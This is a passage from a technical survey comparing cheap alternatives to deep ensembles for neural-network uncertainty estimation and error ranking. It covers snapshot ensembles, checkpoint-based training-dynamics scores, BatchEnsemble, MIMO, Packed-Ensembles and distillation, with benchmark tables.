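Averaging copies from ordinary training barely helped in three of the four tests. The early copies were inaccurate, and the late ones made nearly identical predictions. Restarting from new random weights helped on CIFAR-100 but hurt on CIFAR-10, where the short training evidently reduced accuracy more than averaging raised it. Snapshots did best in all four tests because each cycle builds on the previous one but still ends with a somewhat different network.

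Huang and colleagues also compared snapshots with networks each trained for a full 300 epochs. On CIFAR-100, the snapshot ensemble of 40-layer DenseNets did about as well as an ensemble of two such networks, using the training compute of one.

### Fast geometric ensembling

Fast geometric ensembling, from *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018), uses much shorter cycles than snapshot ensembling. It builds on the discovery that simple paths of low training error can connect separately trained networks. *Traversing Between Modes in Function Space for Fast Ensembling* (2023) describes this discovery as the basis for collecting members along such paths. In the version that Ashukha and colleagues tested in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, a network first trains for 160 epochs on an ordinary schedule. The learning rate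 then falls and rises linearly every two or four epochs, and the method saves one copy per cycle. Ten members with four-epoch cycles need 200 epochs, compared with 400 for ten snapshots with 40-epoch cycles. The weights move less in each short cycle, so the members are more alike.

Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, extended the idea from paths to multi-dimensional regions of low loss. Their method needs only a few more epochs after ordinary training, and they report that it outperforms separately trained ensembles in accuracy, calibration and robustness to distribution shift. This makes it a serious alternative for general use, but none of these measures shows how well its scores separate its errors from its correct predictions.

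### How many separate networks a cheap ensemble is worth

Ten snapshots and ten separate networks use the same computation per prediction, but they are not equally good. Ashukha and colleagues proposed the deep ensemble equivalent to put a number on the difference. It is the smallest number of separately trained networks whose average does at least as well as the cheap ensemble:

$$\text{DEE}(k) = \min\{\,l \ge 1 : \text{CLL}_{\text{separate}}(l) \ge \text{CLL}_{\text{cheap}}(k)\,\}.$$

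Here $k$ is the number of members in the ensemble being evaluated. CLL, the calibrated log-likelihood, is the average logarithm of the probability given to the true class after temperature scaling. Linear interpolation gives the CLL values between whole numbers of separate networks. If two separate networks have a CLL of −0.17, three have −0.16 and the ensemble being evaluated has −0.165, that ensemble is equivalent to 2.5 separate networks.

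The table shows some of their results.

| Network and data | 5 snapshots | 10 snapshots | 50 snapshots | 10 fast geometric members | 50 fast geometric members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 21.9 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 14.6 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 16.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 |
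| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Both methods were much better than Monte Carlo dropout, which never matched more than 1.5 separately trained networks on the CIFAR datasets, even with 100 passes. But a fast geometric ensemble with fifty members matched fewer than eight separately trained networks in every case, and fewer than two on ImageNet.

The effect on the amount of training varies just as much. Each snapshot took 40 epochs on the CIFAR datasets, while a separate VGG16 took 400 and a separate ResNet-110 took 300. On CIFAR-10, ten VGG16 snapshots took 400 epochs to match 4.7 separate networks, which would have taken 1,880. On CIFAR-100, fifty ResNet-110 snapshots took 2,000 epochs to match separate networks that would have taken 1,410, and needed about ten times as much computation per prediction. Across the CIFAR tests, methods that collect copies during training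 typically needed a half to a fifth as many epochs as deep ensembles of equal quality, but up to 25 times as much computation per prediction.

The five ResNet-110 snapshots on CIFAR-10 had an error rate of 4.85%, slightly worse than the 4.69% of one ordinary network. Huang and colleagues, however, found that five snapshots of the same kind of network did better than a single network. The difference probably comes from the baseline. Ashukha and colleagues trained the single network for 300 epochs instead of 200 because they found that shorter training left it underfitted. Part of a snapshot ensemble's apparent advantage can therefore come from comparing it with an undertrained network.

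The reference ensemble can also be too weak. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of about 70 WideResNet snapshots matched an ensemble of 100 separately trained networks. The researchers suspect that the separate networks needed longer training or a different schedule.

In these experiments, calibrated log-likelihood had a correlation above 0.95 with accuracy, so the deep ensemble equivalent mostly reflects how many answers are right rather than how well the ensemble ranks errors. An ensemble that matches three networks on this measure could match more or fewer on AURC.

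### One network and ten random crops

Test-time augmentation runs one network on randomly cropped and flipped versions of the same image and averages the predictions. It needs no extra training or storage, and Ashukha and colleagues found that it performed surprisingly well on ImageNet.

| System (ResNet-50, ImageNet) | Error rate, 10 runs | Error rate, 50 runs | Negative CLL, 10 runs | Negative CLL, 50 runs |
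|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots, standard crop | 21.75% | 21.48% | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| One network, random crops | 21.60% | 21.06% | 0.851 | 0.805 |
| Separate networks, standard crop | 20.90% | 20.63% | 0.805 | 0.788 |

(Lower is better in every column.)

A single network run on ten random crops of each image did about as well as ten snapshots, and with fifty crops it did better. Separately trained networks still did best, and giving each one a different crop improved them further. For large photographs, random crops are therefore worth trying before a snapshot ensemble. They helped strong ensembles less on the CIFAR datasets, whose tiny images leave less room for varied crops.

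### Why copies from one run share mistakes

Networks trained from separate random starts reach different solutions, which *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes as separated by barriers of high loss. A snapshot instead starts from the weights of the previous one. If the network has learned to recognise cars by their wheels, a restart may disturb that feature without replacing it, and the next snapshot will probably fail on many of the same cars as the previous one.

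Huang and colleagues tested how different their snapshots were by gradually blending the weights of an earlier snapshot with those of the last one. For most snapshots, the error rate rose partway through the blend, which suggests that the restarts had moved the network into a different region. The last few copies from ordinary training appeared to share a region, which fits Fort and colleagues' finding of similar predictions. Restarts reduce this similarity, but the deep ensemble equivalents suggest that much of it usually remains.

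A formula shows how much similarity can cost. Suppose all members are equally accurate on average, and their deviations from the average prediction have variance $V$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two members. The expected Brier score is then

$$\mathbb{E}[B_M] = B_\infty + V\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right),$$

where $B_\infty$ is the score of an infinitely large ensemble of separate networks. This equals the score of $M/(1 + (M-1)\rho)$ separate networks. If the correlation is 0.5, five members are worth 1.7 networks, fifty are worth just under two, and no number is worth more than two. If it is 0.2, the limit is five.

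Real snapshots vary in accuracy and correlation. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) notes that early snapshots are diverse but inaccurate, while later ones are accurate but more correlated. *Interpretable Diversity Analysis* (2023) describes the same trade-off. However, the VGG16 equivalents kept rising almost in proportion to the number of snapshots, so the correlation there must have been low enough for later cycles to keep adding something new.

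Using snapshots from a single training run can worsen error ranking in two ways. If later snapshots repeat a confident mistake from earlier ones, averaging leaves its confidence score high, as it does for any mistake that all ensemble members share. Inaccurate early snapshots also assign low confidence to inputs that the finished network gets right. Including them lowers the scores of these correct answers, which can then rank below mistakes that every snapshot makes confidently.

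So snapshots should improve error ranking less than the same number of separate networks. The snapshot experiments described here measured error rates and log-likelihood, not error ranking, so how much less is still unknown.

### Rejecting inputs whose label changed late

Checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, can be informative even when they are too inaccurate to average. *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2022) uses checkpoints from ordinary training and measures how often their labels for an input differ from the final network's label. Many training systems already save checkpoints, so the method may need no change to training.

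Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, gives the latest form of the score. With $J$ checkpoints in order of training,

$$s(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{J}\left(\frac{j}{J}\right)^{\beta} a_j(x),$$

where $a_j(x)$ is 1 if checkpoint $j$ predicts a different label from the final network and 0 if it predicts the same one. The system answers with the final network's label if $s(x)$ is at or below a threshold, and abstains otherwise. The exponent $\beta$ controls how much more a late disagreement counts than an early one.

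Suppose there are ten checkpoints and $\beta$ is 2. An input whose label differed at the first three checkpoints has a score of $0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.14$. An input whose label differed only at the ninth has a score of 0.81, so the system rejects it first. If $\beta$ were zero, every disagreement would count equally and the order would reverse.

The method uses this weighting because easy training examples tend to get their final label early and keep it. Rabanser and colleagues found that disagreement with the final label was rare on training data and became less variable as training went on. They reason that a test input whose predicted label is still changing late in training does not behave like an example the network has learned, so its final label is more likely to be wrong. They test this experimentally but offer no guarantee that it holds.

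Rabanser's thesis uses an artificial example to show how the score can catch ambiguity. He trained a linear classifier on two classes of points that formed overlapping clouds. As the clouds moved closer together, the final classifier stayed confident over large areas where the classes were mixed. But small shifts in its boundary during training kept switching the predicted labels in those areas, so the score there was high. Disagreement among separately trained networks can miss this kind of ambiguity, as in the earlier coin-toss example.

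### How this differs from averaging checkpoints

Rabanser and Papernot describe the method as ensembling intermediate checkpoints, but it uses only the checkpoints' predicted labels and does not average their probabilities. Rabanser considered continuous measures, such as the entropy at each checkpoint, but regards a change of label as a more direct sign of a possible error. The training-dynamics score never changes the final network's answer, so any improvement in selective risk comes only from how it ranks predictions.

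An inaccurate early checkpoint does little harm because its disagreements carry little weight. This may be why ordinary checkpoints are useful here even though Huang and colleagues found almost no benefit from averaging them.

For regression, the score replaces $a_j(x)$ with the distance between a checkpoint's predicted value and the final one. An input whose prediction was still changing late in training gets a high score.

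### Results and costs of the training-dynamics score

The 2022 paper measured each method's highest coverage at a given error rate. It used an earlier version of the score with different weights. Softmax here means the maximum softmax probability of a single network.

| Dataset | Error rate | Training dynamics | Self-adaptive training | Softmax | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2% | 91.2% | 90.3% | 85.8% | 86.1% |
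| CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 75.9% | 76.0% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| SVHN | 2% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 97.6% | 97.9% |
| SVHN | 0.5% | 88.1% | 87.9% | 70.0% | 70.1% |
| Cats & Dogs | 2% | 97.7% | 98.2% | 95.1% | 95.7% |
| Cats & Dogs | 0.5% | 85.7% | 86.0% | 68.4% | 70.1% |

The gain over softmax is large, especially at the strict target on SVHN and on Cats & Dogs, where coverage rose by 17 to 18 percentage points. This suggests that the training history contains information about errors that the final probabilities do not. The score did about as well as self-adaptive training, so its main advantage over that method is that it needs no special loss function. Deep Gamblers and SelectiveNet usually did slightly worse than either.

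These tests did not include a deep ensemble, so they don't show whether the score can replace one. In his thesis, Rabanser presents the score as a way to avoid the computation that deep ensembles require. It needs one training run instead of several, and it can match an ensemble's computation at prediction time if the number of checkpoints equals the number of members. Each checkpoint must be stored and run on every input, so a score based on fifty checkpoints would need far more computation per prediction than an ensemble of five.

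Rabanser contrasts late checkpoints, which show instability around one solution, with separate networks, which settle in different solutions. The two approaches could be combined by saving checkpoints for each member of a deep ensemble, calculating the score within each training run and averaging the results. If the two signals identify different mistakes, the combination should rank errors better than either one alone. But storage and computation would grow with the number of members times the number of checkpoints, which would lose most of the savings from using a single training run.

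The score also misses errors where the network gives an input the same wrong label at every checkpoint. These inputs score zero, as do the easiest correct answers, and like vote disagreement, the score cannot rank inputs that tie at zero.

### Early checkpoints for easy inputs

In *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) examine the ranking of a network's most confident predictions. They argue that a fully trained network's confidence scores are biased on inputs that should receive very high confidence. They attribute this bias to the training process and compare it to overfitting, since the scores for easy inputs get worse while the network is still learning to classify harder ones.

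The method takes the confidence scores for these easy inputs from earlier snapshots, saved long before the network is good enough to use as a classifier. If a finished network gives two inputs confidences of 0.9998 and 0.9999, the difference may be only noise from the last steps of training. If an early snapshot gave the first input 0.97 and the second 0.80, there is a much clearer reason to accept the first before the second.

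Geifman and colleagues report that the method gave consistently better uncertainty estimates than all methods known at the time. Their comparison predates Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training, so it does not show how the method ranks today.

This is compatible with the training-dynamics score, which gives early checkpoints the least weight, because the two methods use early checkpoints for different purposes. An early checkpoint's wrong label on a hard input is weak evidence, because the network may not have learned that input yet. But its confidence on easy inputs can still separate predictions that the finished network scores almost identically, so early confidence could help break the ties among inputs whose labels never changed.

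## Ensembles that share weights

Saving copies of a network from one training run reduces the computation needed to train an ensemble, but a system still has to store every copy and run each one on every input. Other designs build all the members into one network, which can reduce storage, computation per prediction, or both. The main risk is that members that share most of their weights will make the same mistakes. Researchers have tested these designs mostly on accuracy, calibration and out-of-distribution detection, and only rarely on selective risk.

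### One trunk with several heads

A multi-head network passes each input through a shared series of layers, the trunk, and then through $M$ separate branches, or heads. Each head produces its own class probabilities, and the network averages them. The trunk runs once per input, so only the heads add computation.

The main choice is where to split the network. *Why M Heads are Better than One* argues that the first layers of an image classifier learn simple, generic features that vary little between networks, so an ensemble gains little from separate copies of those layers. It tested different split points on ImageNet and called the resulting networks TreeNets. The table shows results for five-branch TreeNets based on CaffeNet, an older architecture with five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones.

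| Last shared layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (five separate networks) | 59.5% |
| First convolutional layer | 59.6% |
| Second | 59.3% |
| Third | 58.4% |
| Fourth | 57.7% |
| Fifth | 55.3% |
| All layers (one network) | 56.8% |

Sharing the first two layers barely reduced the ensemble's accuracy. Accuracy fell with each further shared layer, and an ensemble that shared all five convolutional layers was less accurate than a single network.

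With a second architecture, Network in Network, four branches were more accurate than four separate networks at every split point (about 65.6% against 64.1%). The individual branches were 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than separately trained members. The paper suggests that the shared layers learn better features because every branch helps train them. If so, the ensemble improved because its members were better, not because they differed more, and the improvement may not lower confidence on the remaining mistakes. The experiments measured only accuracy, so they don't show whether it does.

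Sharing only the first layers also saves little storage, because those layers contain few of the weights. The best Network in Network version had 7% fewer weights than the separate networks.

### Why heads on the same features agree

Suppose each head is a single linear layer. For any fixed set of features, cross-entropy is a convex function of the head's weights. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that most training recipes include, makes the minimum unique. All the heads therefore move towards the same solution, whatever their random starting weights.

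Heads with several layers can reach different solutions, but they all use the same features from the trunk. If the trunk recognises cars only by their wheels, no head can recognise a car whose wheels are hidden.

In *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (2020), Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues found that heads separated only at the last layer gave nearly identical predictions on all the CIFAR-10 test images. On CIFAR-100, a wide ResNet with three such heads was 79.5% accurate, compared with 79.8% for the ordinary network and 82.7% for an ensemble of four separate networks.

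Splitting the network before the last of its three groups of layers raised accuracy to 80.8%. But that group contains about three-quarters of the weights, so a network with three copies of it is about 2.5 times as large as the original. An earlier split makes the members more varied but saves much less storage.

On ImageNet, a TreeNet with two branches reached 78.1% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for four separate networks. However, Havasi and colleagues trained the TreeNet for 150 epochs and the separate networks for only 90, so the difference may not be due to sharing weights.

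### BatchEnsemble

In BatchEnsemble, the members differ slightly in every layer instead of only in the last ones. Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, give each layer one shared weight matrix $W$, with $m$ rows for its inputs and $n$ columns for its outputs. Member $i$ has two vectors of its own, $r_i$ with one number per input and $s_i$ with one number per output. Its weight matrix is

$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^\top),$$

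where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. The product $r_i s_i^\top$ is a rank-one matrix, which means that all its rows are multiples of one another.

The computer never has to build $W_i$. For an input $x$, the member's output number $b$, before the activation function, is

$$\sum_{a=1}^{m} W_{ab}\, r_{i,a}\, s_{i,b}\, x_a = s_{i,b} \sum_{a=1}^{m} W_{ab}\,(r_{i,a}\, x_a).$$

The factor $s_{i,b}$ can move outside the sum because it does not depend on $a$. In vector form,

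$$W_i^\top x = \left(W^\top (x \circ r_i)\right) \circ s_i.$$

Each member therefore scales the inputs by $r_i$, applies the shared matrix, and scales the outputs by $s_i$. To run all the members together, stack $M$ copies of the input as the rows of a matrix $X$, and stack the members' vectors as the rows of $R$ and $S$. The layer then computes

$$Y = \phi\left(\left((X \circ R)\,W\right) \circ S\right),$$

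where $\phi$ is the activation function and each row of $Y$ is one member's output.

### What BatchEnsemble saves

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has 1,000,000 shared weights, and each member adds 2,000 numbers. Four members need 1,008,000 numbers, compared with 4,000,000 for four separate layers. *TabM* (2024), which applies the method to tabular data, also gives each member its own bias vector, which would add 1,000 numbers per member.

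Prediction still takes as much arithmetic as $M$ passes, because $X$ has $M$ rows for every input. In this layer, four members need 4 million multiply-accumulate operations, the same as four separate networks, plus 8,000 multiplications for the scaling.

Any time saved comes from running the members in parallel on hardware that would otherwise be partly idle. Wen and colleagues report that four members ran three times as fast as four separate networks. Havasi and colleagues found no such benefit on their hardware, where the weight-sharing ensemble and the separate networks both took about 2.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.6 for one network.

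Training can also be slow. One version divides each batch among the members, so each of four members sees only a quarter of the data per epoch. Wen and colleagues trained for 50% more epochs to compensate. Another version repeats every example for every member. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026), training four members this way took 61 minutes, compared with 75 for four separate networks and 15 for one.

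### Does it behave like an ensemble?

In the original results, BatchEnsemble was 95.9% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.3% for one network and 96.3% for four separate networks. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 80.3%, 78.3% and 81.0%. BatchEnsemble thus achieved about two-thirds to three-quarters of the accuracy gain from using four separate networks, although its longer training may account for some of this.

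Zamyatin and colleagues got much worse results with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table includes accuracy on heavily corrupted images, mutual information on the ordinary test images, and the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. Each ensemble had four members or passes.

| System | Accuracy | Accuracy, corrupted | Mutual information | AUROC, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
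| One network | 94.1% | 55.8% | – | 0.893 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 57.8% | 0.022 | 0.884 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 54.7% | 0.002 | 0.888 |
| Separate networks | 95.2% | 57.5% | 0.037 | 0.924 |

BatchEnsemble performed about as well as a single network, and its members made nearly the same predictions. It is therefore unlikely to detect errors much better than a single network, though the study did not measure error detection.

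The researchers point out that the method restricts how members can differ. Dividing one member's weight matrix by another's, entry by entry, always gives a rank-one matrix, which is not generally true of separate networks. This restriction alone does not prove that members must make similar predictions, but in a further test with small fully connected networks on MNIST, they ended up with almost the same weights and almost never disagreed.

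### Size and starting values

Zamyatin and colleagues attribute much of the conflict to scale, because the original study used wider networks and trained them for several times as many epochs. Wen and colleagues expected BatchEnsemble to help most when a network is large relative to its training data. In that case, training changes the weights less, so the members keep more of their initial differences.

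The results in *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (Laurent, Lafage and colleagues, 2022) fit this explanation fairly well. On CIFAR-100, BatchEnsemble was less accurate than a single network when both used a ResNet-18 (71.2% against 75.1%) or a ResNet-50 (66.6% against 78.3%), but more accurate when both used a wide ResNet (82.3% against 80.3%). On ImageNet, which has far more training images, BatchEnsemble was less accurate than a single network with both an ordinary ResNet-50 and a larger version.

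The starting values of $r_i$ and $s_i$ may also matter. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* describes them as important for performance and compares random signs (each number starts at 1 or −1) with random values centred on 1. With random signs, the starting weights of two members have an average cosine similarity of zero. Zamyatin and colleagues used values with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives an average similarity of about 0.64. Their members therefore started out much more alike, which could explain part of the poor result.

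### Selective prediction on tabular data

In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) measured performance at different coverages, which most studies of weight-sharing ensembles leave out. They compared BatchEnsemble with separate networks, Monte Carlo dropout and a single network, with ten members in each ensemble. The tasks used tabular or time-series data instead of images. They ranked inputs by the entropy of the averaged probabilities for classification and by the standard deviation of the prediction for regression.

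| Dataset | Result |
|---|---|
| Adult (income) | BatchEnsemble was the most accurate at every coverage, followed by separate networks |
| Breast Cancer, Phoneme | All four methods were about equal |
| California (house prices) | Separate networks had lower errors at 30% to 65% coverage |
| Diabetes (disease progression) | BatchEnsemble was best at 30% to 35% coverage, separate networks at 45% to 80% |
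| Electric (electricity production) | BatchEnsemble was best at 60% to 100% coverage and tied with separate networks below that |
| Temperature (daily minimum) | BatchEnsemble had the lowest errors at every coverage |

These results suggest that BatchEnsemble can match separate networks at selective prediction on small tabular and forecasting tasks. They do not show that it ranks errors equally well, since on Adult, for example, it was already the most accurate method when it made a prediction for every case. Some datasets are also very small. Breast Cancer has only 569 cases, a fifth of them for testing.

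Blørstad and colleagues suspect that BatchEnsemble does worse on images because convolutional layers reuse weights across the image, which makes it harder for the members to differ. They acknowledge that this does not explain the poor result on MNIST, where the network had no convolutional layers. Zamyatin and colleagues also tried a version that varied the weights inside each convolutional filter. It raised mutual information on CIFAR-10 from 0.002 to 0.010, still far below the 0.037 of separate networks, and lowered accuracy to 93.1%.

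Layer size may be another reason, since the tabular networks had hidden layers of only 32 units. A layer with 32 inputs and 32 outputs has 1,024 shared weights, and the ten members' own vectors, including biases, add 960 numbers. In the 1,000-by-1,000 layer, the four members' own numbers add less than 1%. Members of the small networks can therefore differ much more from one another. BatchEnsemble still saved most of the storage on Adult, where it needed 7,584 parameters, compared with 46,100 for ten separate networks.

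For an image classifier, it makes sense to measure how much BatchEnsemble's members disagree on held-out images before relying on it. If they hardly disagree, the extra computation per prediction is probably wasted.

### Training each head on a different image

MIMO, short for multi-input multi-output, is Havasi and colleagues' way of getting the heads of one network to learn different things. It works as follows:

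1. Widen the first layer so that it takes $M$ images at once, and give the network $M$ heads.
2. At each training step, choose $M$ images independently and feed them in together. Train the first head to classify the first image, the second head to classify the second image, and so on.
3. To make a prediction, feed in $M$ copies of the same image and average the heads' probabilities.

During training, the second image contains no information about the first image's label, so the first head learns to ignore features of the second image. The network gradually divides into subnetworks. When the researchers changed one input at a time, almost every internal unit responded to only one of the inputs. The subnetworks' predictions were as varied as those of separately trained networks.

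MIMO changes only the first and last layers, so a wide ResNet grows from 36.48 million weights to 36.49 million, and computation rises by about 0.01%. The table compares MIMO with the other designs on CIFAR-100, using the same wide ResNet. Log-loss is the cross-entropy on test data, and lower is better.

| System | Accuracy | Log-loss | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 79.8% | 0.875 | 0.63 |
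| Three heads, split at the last layer | 79.5% | 0.834 | 0.64 |
| TreeNet with three branches | 80.8% | 0.777 | 0.96 |
| BatchEnsemble of four | 81.5% | 0.740 | 2.55 |
| MIMO with three heads | 82.0% | 0.690 | 0.64 |
| Four separate networks of half the width | 81.5% | 0.694 | 0.82 |
| Four separate networks of full width | 82.7% | 0.666 | 2.54 |

MIMO gave about three-quarters of the full ensemble's gain in accuracy in almost the same prediction time as one network. But training it took about as much compute as training the ensemble, because it repeated each batch of images four times and trained for 250 epochs instead of 200.

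### When one network is too small to divide

The subnetworks share the network's capacity, so each becomes less accurate as their number grows. In the tests with the wide ResNet, the combined prediction was best with two to four subnetworks.

A ResNet-50 could not fit even two independent subnetworks on ImageNet. MIMO therefore gave both heads the same training image with probability $\rho$, which let them share some features. At $\rho = 0$ the heads learn independently, and at $\rho = 1$ they always receive the same image, as in an ordinary multi-head network. With $\rho = 0.6$, MIMO was 77.5% accurate, compared with 76.1% for one network. Four separate networks also reached 77.5%, but with 90 epochs of training instead of MIMO's 150.

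Laurent and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. On CIFAR-100 with a wide ResNet, their MIMO network was 80.2% accurate and the ordinary one 80.3%. They report using $\rho = 1$. If $\rho$ has the same meaning in their paper, all the heads received the same image at each training step, and the comparison is weak evidence about MIMO as its inventors intended it.

### Packed-Ensembles

The four half-width networks in the table did almost as well as MIMO, although they were an ordinary ensemble. Together they had about as many weights as one full-width network. Laurent and colleagues introduced Packed-Ensembles, which run small networks like these side by side in one pass.

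Grouped convolutions can run several ensemble members in a single forward pass. In an ordinary convolutional layer, every output channel uses every input channel. A grouped convolution divides the channels into groups, and each output channel uses only the inputs in its own group. If the groups stay separate throughout the network, each one is an independent member with its own weights.

An ordinary layer with $C$ input channels, $C'$ output channels and filters of size $k$ by $k$ has $CC'k^2$ weights. The packed version has

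$$M \cdot \frac{\alpha C}{M} \cdot \frac{\alpha C'}{M} \cdot \frac{k^2}{\gamma} = \frac{\alpha^2}{M\gamma}\,CC'k^2.$$

Each member is $\alpha/M$ times as wide as the original network, and $\gamma$ is the number of further groups within each member. With $M = 4$, $\alpha = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, each member has half the original width, and the ensemble has as many weights in total as the original network. Setting $\gamma$ to 2 halves that total. Setting $\alpha = M$, with $\gamma = 1$, gives four full-size networks.

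The table shows accuracy with four members.

| Network and data | One network | Packed-Ensemble | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 76.4% | 78.2% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 78.3% | 81.2% | 80.9% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 77.8% | 77.9% | 79.2% |
| Larger ResNet-50, ImageNet | 80.2% | 81.3% | 82.1% |

Packed-Ensembles matched or beat full-size separate networks when the original network was large for its dataset. On ImageNet, the ordinary ResNet-50 gained almost nothing from packing, even with $\alpha = 3$, which makes the packed convolutional layers 2.25 times as large as the originals. Like MIMO, Packed-Ensembles works best when the original network has spare capacity.

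The separate wide ResNets may also have been a weak baseline on CIFAR-100. Their log-loss was 0.903, compared with 0.666 for the same kind of ensemble in Havasi and colleagues' tests. The Packed-Ensemble's log-loss of 0.678 was much better than the first result but slightly worse than the second.

### Selective risk for the two one-pass designs

Accuracy gains on CIFAR-100 do not guarantee better selective prediction on other data. In Xia and Bouganis' ImageNet test, described earlier, a Packed-Ensemble had slightly lower coverage at 5% risk than a single ResNet-50.

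*Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which presents a software library for uncertainty methods, reports selective risk for both MIMO and Packed-Ensembles with a vision transformer.

| Measure | Packed-Ensemble | MIMO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.2% | 80.6% |
| AURC | 5.48% | 4.84% |
| AUGRC | 4.26% | 3.80% |
| Coverage at 5% risk | 62.0% | 65.7% |
| Risk at 80% coverage | 10.9% | 9.6% |

MIMO was better on every measure, mainly because it made fewer errors. The formula that relates AUGRC to accuracy gives error-detection AUROCs of about 0.87 for the Packed-Ensemble and 0.88 for MIMO. If both had ranked their errors equally well, MIMO's higher accuracy would have produced about four-fifths of the difference in AUGRC. These figures compare the two designs only with each other, so they do not show how much worse either is than separate networks.

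Packed-Ensembles may be more useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Laurent and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.882 for Packed-Ensembles at telling ordinary images from pictures of textures, compared with 0.834 for an ensemble of separate networks and 0.809 for a single network.

### Distilling an ensemble into one network

Distillation first trains a full ensemble, then trains a single new network, the student, to reproduce the ensemble's predictions. Only the student is needed after training, so prediction takes the same storage and compute as it does with one network. Training takes more compute than training the ensemble alone.

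In the usual version, the student's probabilities $q_k$ should match the ensemble's averaged probabilities $\bar p_k$, and the loss is their cross-entropy. Training the student on each member's output separately would give the same loss:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(-\sum_{k} p_k^{(m)} \log q_k\right) = -\sum_{k} \bar p_k \log q_k.$$

The student therefore learns nothing about how the members differ. If the average is 0.60, the student's target is the same whether the members all agree or sharply disagree.

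*Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) explains that a student can keep the ensemble's total uncertainty in this way but loses its knowledge uncertainty, which is particularly useful for detecting anomalies. Losing knowledge uncertainty may matter less for error detection, since scores based on averaged probabilities usually rank errors better than scores based on disagreement. The student may also copy the average imperfectly. In Allen-Zhu and Li's CIFAR-100 test, described earlier, the students were more accurate than ordinary networks but less accurate than the ensemble.

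### Keeping the disagreement

Malinin and colleagues proposed ensemble distribution distillation, in which the student learns the spread of the members' predictions as well as their average. For each input, it outputs $K$ positive numbers $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_K$, which define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of class probabilities. Training makes the members' actual probabilities likely under that distribution:

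$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \text{Dir}\left(p^{(m)};\, \beta_1, \dots, \beta_K\right).$$

The average probability of class $k$ is $\beta_k/\beta_0$, where $\beta_0$ is the sum of all the $\beta$ values. A smaller $\beta_0$ means more disagreement. With two classes, $\beta$ values of 60 and 40 give an average of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Values of 0.6 and 0.4 give the same average with a standard deviation of 0.35, and most of the probability lies near 0 and 1. The student's output therefore distinguishes a unanimous prediction from a divided one in a single pass.

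Once the average is fixed, a Dirichlet distribution has only one number left to describe the spread, so it cannot represent, for example, members that agree closely about one class but are divided over two others. *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation* (2020) instead trains the student to predict a normal distribution over the members' logits, with a separate variance for each logit. On CIFAR-10, this student was slightly less accurate than the ensemble and about as well calibrated.

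Malinin and colleagues tested error detection directly on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Distribution distillation came close to the ensemble's accuracy and detected misclassifications better than ordinary networks or ordinary distillation. This is good evidence that keeping information about the spread of the ensemble's predictions can improve error detection in a single network. They did not report an advantage over the ensemble itself.

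### Costs and gaps compared

Separate networks are still a strong baseline for ensembles that share weights. *probly* (2026) benchmarked many uncertainty methods and found no single best one, but deep ensembles were consistently among the best across selective prediction, out-of-distribution detection and active learning (choosing which examples to label).

The table gives resource use as a multiple of one network's and accuracy gaps in percentage points on CIFAR-100. The first four gaps come from Havasi and colleagues and compare each design with four separate networks. The gap for Packed-Ensembles is the range across Laurent and colleagues' three architectures, and the gap for distillation compares Allen-Zhu and Li's students with their ensemble of ten.

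| Design | Training | Storage | Prediction | Accuracy gap | Evidence on selective risk or error detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate networks | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | Usually better AURC than one network |
| Three heads, split at the last layer | About 1 | About 1 | About 1 | −3.2 | Accuracy and calibration only |
| TreeNet with three branches | About 1.5 or more | About 2.5 | 1.5 | −1.9 | Accuracy and calibration only |
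| BatchEnsemble of four | 1.5 to 4 | About 1 | 4 in arithmetic, sometimes less in time | −1.2 | Similar to separate networks on small tabular and forecasting tasks |
| MIMO with three heads | About 4 | About 1 | About 1 | −0.7 | Lower AURC than Packed-Ensembles on a vision transformer |
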